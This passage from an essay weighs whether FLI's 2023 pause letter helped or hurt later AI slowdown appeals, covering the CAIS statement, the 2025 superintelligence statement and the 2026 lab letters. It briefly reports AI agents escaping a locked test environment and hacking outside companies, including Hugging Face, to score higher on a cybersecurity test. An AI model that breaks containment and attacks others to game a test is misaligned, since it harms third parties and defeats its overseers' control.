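FLI's defenders can credit the letter with this success. They can argue that after companies had spent two months refusing to pause, a statement that asked nothing of them looked reasonable, and signing it repaired any damage to their reputations. The radical flank experiments give this argument little support, but a chief executive deciding what to sign may care more than the public does about how a refusal would look. Confirming the argument would require evidence from the lab heads, such as a message saying that they signed because they had turned down FLI.

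Critics conclude instead that FLI could have written a single-sentence statement in March, since one won over Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May. Hendrycks's account supports them, because he says industry leaders already held these fears in private. Nothing in the May statement depends on events in April. FLI also knew from writing its Asilomar AI Principles how to draft a text for broad agreement.

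Defenders can answer that the lab heads had grown used to discussing the danger publicly by late May, and that some of them might have refused to sign in March. The lab heads had met President Biden in May, Altman had testified in the Senate, and in the week before the statement he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI safety. A weaker answer is that Hinton still worked for Google in March. According to Meyer, he had avoided criticising any company while he worked for it. But the statement criticises no company, and Hassabis and several senior people at Google signed it without resigning. Hinton could probably have done the same, though he might have hesitated if nobody senior had gone first.

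I would be surprised if FLI could have gotten everyone who signed the May statement to sign in March, but it could very likely have gotten more lab leaders than it did.

A consensus statement would not have replaced the pause letter, because FLI also wanted AI development to slow down. FLI could have published the statement first and demanded a pause later. A lab head who had already called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority would have found it more awkward to refuse to say what would make his company stop. But his lawyers and advisers might have guessed that a demand would follow and told him not to sign. Still, FLI would have been building on agreement instead of starting with the request the labs were most certain to refuse.

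### The price of a signature

CAIS's longer and more powerful list of lab signatories does not prove that its statement had more effect. Altman could sign the statement and still train a larger model without contradicting himself, which he could not have done with the pause letter. A signature on the letter would have shown the public much more about what a lab was willing to do, which is partly why no head of a leading lab signed it.

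A later FLI statement helps show whether lab leaders signed CAIS's sentence because it was short or because it asked little of them. The statement, released in October 2025, was also short, but it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with Prince Harry and former members of Congress. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported as notable that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed too. In 2023, the chief executives of both companies had signed CAIS's sentence. Much had changed in between, and a ban is a bigger request than a six-month pause, but being short was not enough to attract lab leaders to a statement that asked them to stop.

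The organisers of the July 2026 letter from lab employees chose a different compromise, asking for preparations to slow AI development without describing the full threat. Mowshowitz points out that this lets people sign without accepting a particular view of the risks. CAIS, by contrast, had named the gravest danger but proposed no remedy.

Krueger, who proposed a one-sentence statement with no demands in 2023, no longer thinks that naming the danger is enough. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) says the world didn't listen to the experts' warning that year and wishes it had. He accuses Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the statement, of having since dropped a commitment not to release systems that might cause catastrophic harm, on the grounds that others were racing ahead. He now runs a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He asks for far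 more than FLI did, calling for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs.

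## The charge that the letter came too early and weakened later appeals

By 2026 Krueger was asking for far more than FLI had asked for in 2023. Some people who share his fears think that FLI made such demands harder to win, because it raised the alarm before there was much to be alarmed about. This charge concerns a delayed cost, so it could be true even if the letter did nothing but good in its first year. The argument has four steps:

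1. FLI gave people the impression that systems just beyond GPT-4 would be dangerous.
2. Companies built such systems, and no catastrophe followed.
3. Politicians and the public concluded that the alarm had been false.
4. They therefore took later warnings less seriously, including warnings with better evidence behind them.

### What FLI had predicted

FLI gave no date for a disaster. It wrote of minds that "might eventually" replace us and of systems nobody could reliably control. It was describing a risk nobody was managing, which can last for years without doing any harm. Calling for a pause because of such a risk doesn't amount to predicting that disaster will come soon.

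FLI drew its line at GPT-4 and told the labs to stop immediately. Someone who knew only that would naturally assume that the danger began with the next model. FLI could have prevented this misunderstanding by adding a sentence saying that the next few models might well be harmless, but that it wanted to stop early because rules and safety research take years. It may have left this out because some of its supporters would have disagreed, or because the admission would have made the warning sound less urgent.

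The second step is easier to accept. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google trained a model with more computation than GPT-4 in December 2023, and in February 2025 xAI released one trained with many times as much as GPT-4. Neither caused a catastrophe. The incident that most alarmed the labs' own leaders came in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even this incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that more capable agents with the same faults could do a great deal of damage.

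### The worry about crying wolf

In 2023 a writer in the effective altruism community suggested that the year's campaigning might have succeeded too early. The writer thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, and possibly twenty or thirty. If so, by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look silly just as the most dangerous period was beginning. The writer did not think it had been wrong to raise the alarm, but wanted campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive.

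Readers disagreed about what the public would think in the meantime. Some expected AI to keep improving so visibly that nobody would laugh at the warnings of 2023, and the writer accepted this as a strong objection. Another reader expected people to worry less after each impressive model that did no harm. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose made a similar point in December 2024, when he told a panel that people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

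Someone in the same community soon answered him. The reply's author had asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was not exhaustive, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were already sympathetic. But the author was right that FLI's letter, the extinction statement and Yudkowsky's article contain no such prediction, and that asking for a rule isn't the same as forecasting disaster without it. The author conceded that some campaigners had asked for strict rules at levels of computation that look far too low in hindsight, which made everyone's warnings easier to dismiss. The author also conceded that the accusation would be fair if AI able to disempower humanity did not appear within ten years.

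The concession about low limits applies to FLI, since companies passed its limit within nine months and nothing terrible happened. Mowshowitz has joked that critics who see no wolf object even to posting a boy to watch the sheep. The joke fits the audits and monitoring FLI proposed, but not the pause, which would have restricted AI development rather than just watched for danger.

In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, used the letter just as the 2023 writer had feared. Anthropic had just become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The group responded that FLI had wanted a pause "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", and that three years later "humans are still around". It added that most "AI doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the loss of all jobs, while American unemployment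 was only 4.3%.

This is good evidence that the letter gave opponents something to use, but it is a poor argument. FLI never forecast extinction by 2026, and nobody had to retreat to the subject of job losses, because the original letter had already asked about the loss of all jobs. The group did concede that Anthropic's arguments seemed more rational than FLI's. Anthropic still had to explain first how its call differed from one made three years earlier.

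A commentary from the National University of Singapore on Anthropic's call also recalled FLI's letter, but its author did not treat the earlier alarm as false. The author thought Anthropic deserved a serious hearing but complained that it had not said what would end the pause. Scott Aaronson had asked FLI the same question in 2023. In this case, the letter hurt the later appeal because readers had now seen the same gap in both proposals.

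There is less sign that the wider public decided the alarm was false. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was as high in 2026 as in the summer of 2023. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among people's worries about AI. That last-place ranking is probably because most people never believed the warning, since very few Americans put AI first among possible causes of extinction even in April 2023. It could also mean that people had believed the warning and then stopped.

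### Open support for a pause as a political cost

Asking for a pause may do political harm even if nobody remembers a false alarm. Some people in AI safety think that anyone who publicly wants a pause, even as an opening bid, gives opponents an argument against every smaller request. A lobbyist fighting a reporting rule can say that its supporters really want to give up America's lead over its rivals, or to bomb data centres. Most safety groups working on American law have therefore asked only for basic reporting and transparency, which are harder to attack. People who defend this approach admit that it makes the groups somewhat less candid.

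Others in the movement think this caution has not achieved its own aims. Like Connor Leahy, they object to asking only for what seems feasible, and they add that the movement has no fallback ready if reporting and transparency prove too weak.

The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill, doesn't show whether the pause letter weakened later appeals. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, but not to pause. Technology companies and investors still fought it hard, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Anyone who blames the letter for that defeat has to show that opponents won support by linking the bill to it. They had other arguments that didn't depend on the letter, such as the risk of driving start-ups out of the state.

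*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from lab employees, is a better test of whether modest wording protects a request. It asks the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but CBS News ran the headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many opponents immediately ignored the difference between preparing to act and acting, and that some cried "international tyranny" at the thought of any groundwork.

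Perhaps reporters and opponents heard a call for a pause because FLI had led them to expect one. A simpler explanation seems to be that people who want tools for slowing AI down usually think they may need to use them, and everyone can see this. Either way, moderate wording did not prevent the attack, but it did attract signatures from the heads of the labs, which FLI's wording had not.

### Landau-Taylor's critique

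Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who doubts several of the premises behind fears of extinction, attacked the movement's whole political strategy in early 2025. He thinks campaigners inspired software entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and other labs by convincing them that superintelligent AI was achievable and enormously powerful, and are now repeating the mistake by trying to convince Western governments of the same thing. He expects a government that believes them to develop the technology for the military, as the United States has done with other powerful technologies for a century. He also denies that slower development would be more careful. In his view, no campaigner has explained why it would be except Yudkowsky, who would wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence.

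Landau-Taylor fears what officials will do if they believe the warnings. This is almost the reverse of the worry about crying wolf, which is that officials will stop believing them. A critic of FLI can hold both views, as long as they concern different officials or different times.

Some history supports Landau-Taylor. Transformer also reports that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI was founded long before the pause letter, and by March 2023 the labs needed no encouragement from FLI.

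The US government's behaviour only partly fits his prediction. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Trump administration publicly championed deregulation because it did not want to hold back American companies in the race with China. Yet fear of cyberattacks led the same officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Once they believed that AI was powerful, they tried both to win the race and to control what the companies released.

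In reply to Landau-Taylor, people in AI safety said they wanted a slowdown to allow time for technical research on controlling AI, which builds up year by year in a way that political reform may not. Some doubted that even a hundred years would be enough. That doubt supports a much longer halt than FLI's and doesn't help defend a six-month one.

### Other reasons for lost momentum

Calls for safety rules lost support in Washington after 2023, and there are at least three explanations that do not involve the letter: industry lobbying, competition with China and the change of administration in January 2025. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. If industry money was the cause, safety bills should have done worst where the industry spent most. If fear of China was the cause, support should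 have dropped when Chinese labs released strong models, mostly among politicians who care about national security. If the change of administration was the cause, support should have dropped suddenly in the United States and changed much less elsewhere. If the letter was the cause, support should have fallen gradually from late 2023, in Europe as well as the United States, as successive stronger models did no great harm, and opponents should have kept mentioning the letter. One research group's commentary shows that opponents could use the letter this way, but not that doing so lost anyone a vote.

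Transformer offers another explanation, which favours FLI. For years, people in AI safety worked mainly through closed meetings with executives and officials, and left the public to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The magazine suggests that such an attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. So the alarm may have come too early for the movement, whether or not it was early relative to the danger. But FLI's letter was one of the few attempts to reach the public, and a campaigner who wanted a broad movement in 2026 would have little reason to wish that FLI had kept to closed meetings in 2023.

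### The appeals of 2025 and 2026

If FLI had used up people's willingness to listen, later appeals should have done badly, especially among people who had rejected the first. The table compares support from the heads of leading labs.

| Date | Appeal | Request | Support from the heads of leading labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
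| October 2025 | FLI's Statement on Superintelligence | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | None prominent |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Build the tools for a coordinated slowdown | Amodei signed; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Slow the improvement of AI, with outside evaluators inside each lab | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk |

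FLI's second appeal asked for more than its first, and the labs kept building. But the second appeal's well-known signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had opposed the six-month pause. The pause letter had therefore not damaged FLI's reputation enough to deter him from signing.

Two other non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the July 2026 letter, according to Notebookcheck. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed within about a day, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which almost 10% of Anthropic's staff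 had signed, but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The statement doesn't mention 2023. Nate Soares, who had signed FLI's letter, called the statement decent "by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He disliked the word "pace" and wanted an acknowledgment that society might need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the merits, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories, whereas FLI had chosen not to soften its letter to attract more of them.

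The objections to the July letter were familiar. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists four: regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the fact that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. Reid Hoffman had accused FLI of virtue signalling in 2023, and China was the most common objection then too. None of the four objections was that people had heard the same warning before and found it false.

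In September, Amodei went further and called on the labs to slow down now. He is careful to say that this doesn't mean halting training. Companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders should confirm that they have done so. His plan has three parts:

- Each lab gives a team of independent evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
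- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the evaluators immediately, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The evaluators are an answer to the question of who would check, which Demis Hassabis and Brookings had raised about FLI's letter.

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Hassabis also backed him. Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that American competitive pressure did not excuse recklessness. In 2023 he had told senators that FLI's letter framed the issue wrongly.

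This pattern is some evidence against the view that FLI's letter weakened later appeals, but it isn't a clean test. The 2026 requests are softer than FLI's, and Amodei wrote as a competitor offering to go first. Those differences must account for some of the extra support.

### Those who still refuse

People with the power to impose a slowdown were less persuaded. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture".

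A president would say "exaggerated" if earlier false alarms had made him sceptical, but he would say it just as readily if he wanted American companies to beat China's or was thinking about the economy. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Sacks's complaint is about motives, so it would apply to any rule a large AI company proposed. It is stronger against Amodei than it was against FLI, which had no product to protect.

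### Groundwork or new evidence

Defenders of the letter can read the appeals of 2026 as a result of it, because FLI had spread the idea of slowing down before the labs needed it. Alternatively, new capabilities and incidents may have persuaded people who would have supported slowing down even without the letter.

Most of those who explained their position cited recent events. Amodei gives two reasons for his call: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. The commenter had since watched AI agents speed up the work of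 the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thought six more months might decide the outcome. An OpenAI employee called the July statement the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable.

That employee presumably thought FLI's letter unreasonable, and signed a better one three years later. Altman and Amodei did something similar. So people inside the labs who had rejected one alarm still responded to new evidence. But they could examine that evidence themselves. Their response is a poor guide to how a senator would react, because he has to rely on other people's warnings and is much more likely to remember the last one.

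The evidence that the letter laid the groundwork for later appeals is weaker. Musk supported both appeals, but he had warned about AI long before either. The July signatories start from a premise in FLI's 2023 FAQ, that no lab can risk slowing down alone, but anyone watching the race could have worked that out. The best individual example is John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article, a reply to the pause letter. The article got him involved, and he now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction. He has also done the movement some harm. CAIS parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs.

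Amodei links to the letter and writes that the idea of slowing down "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

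He has an interest in this view, since his company was among those that ignored FLI's call, and he could hardly say now that it should have stopped. But Scott Alexander, who had no lab to defend, gave much the same reason in 2023 for pausing later. The argument is convincing as a criticism of the pause itself.

However, the time could have been used to develop ways of governing AI as well as for research on models. The July signatories complain that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately. Working out how to inspect a data centre, giving officials the authority to do it, and beginning talks with China could all have started before models were able to hack companies. FLI's 2023 letter asked for some of this, including the tracking of large pools of computing power, alongside the pause, but put the pause in the title. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,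 compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, an ancient tree-like creature who needs a whole day to say hello. If political institutions are that slow, 2023 was a good year to start on the tools, even though it was too early for the pause.
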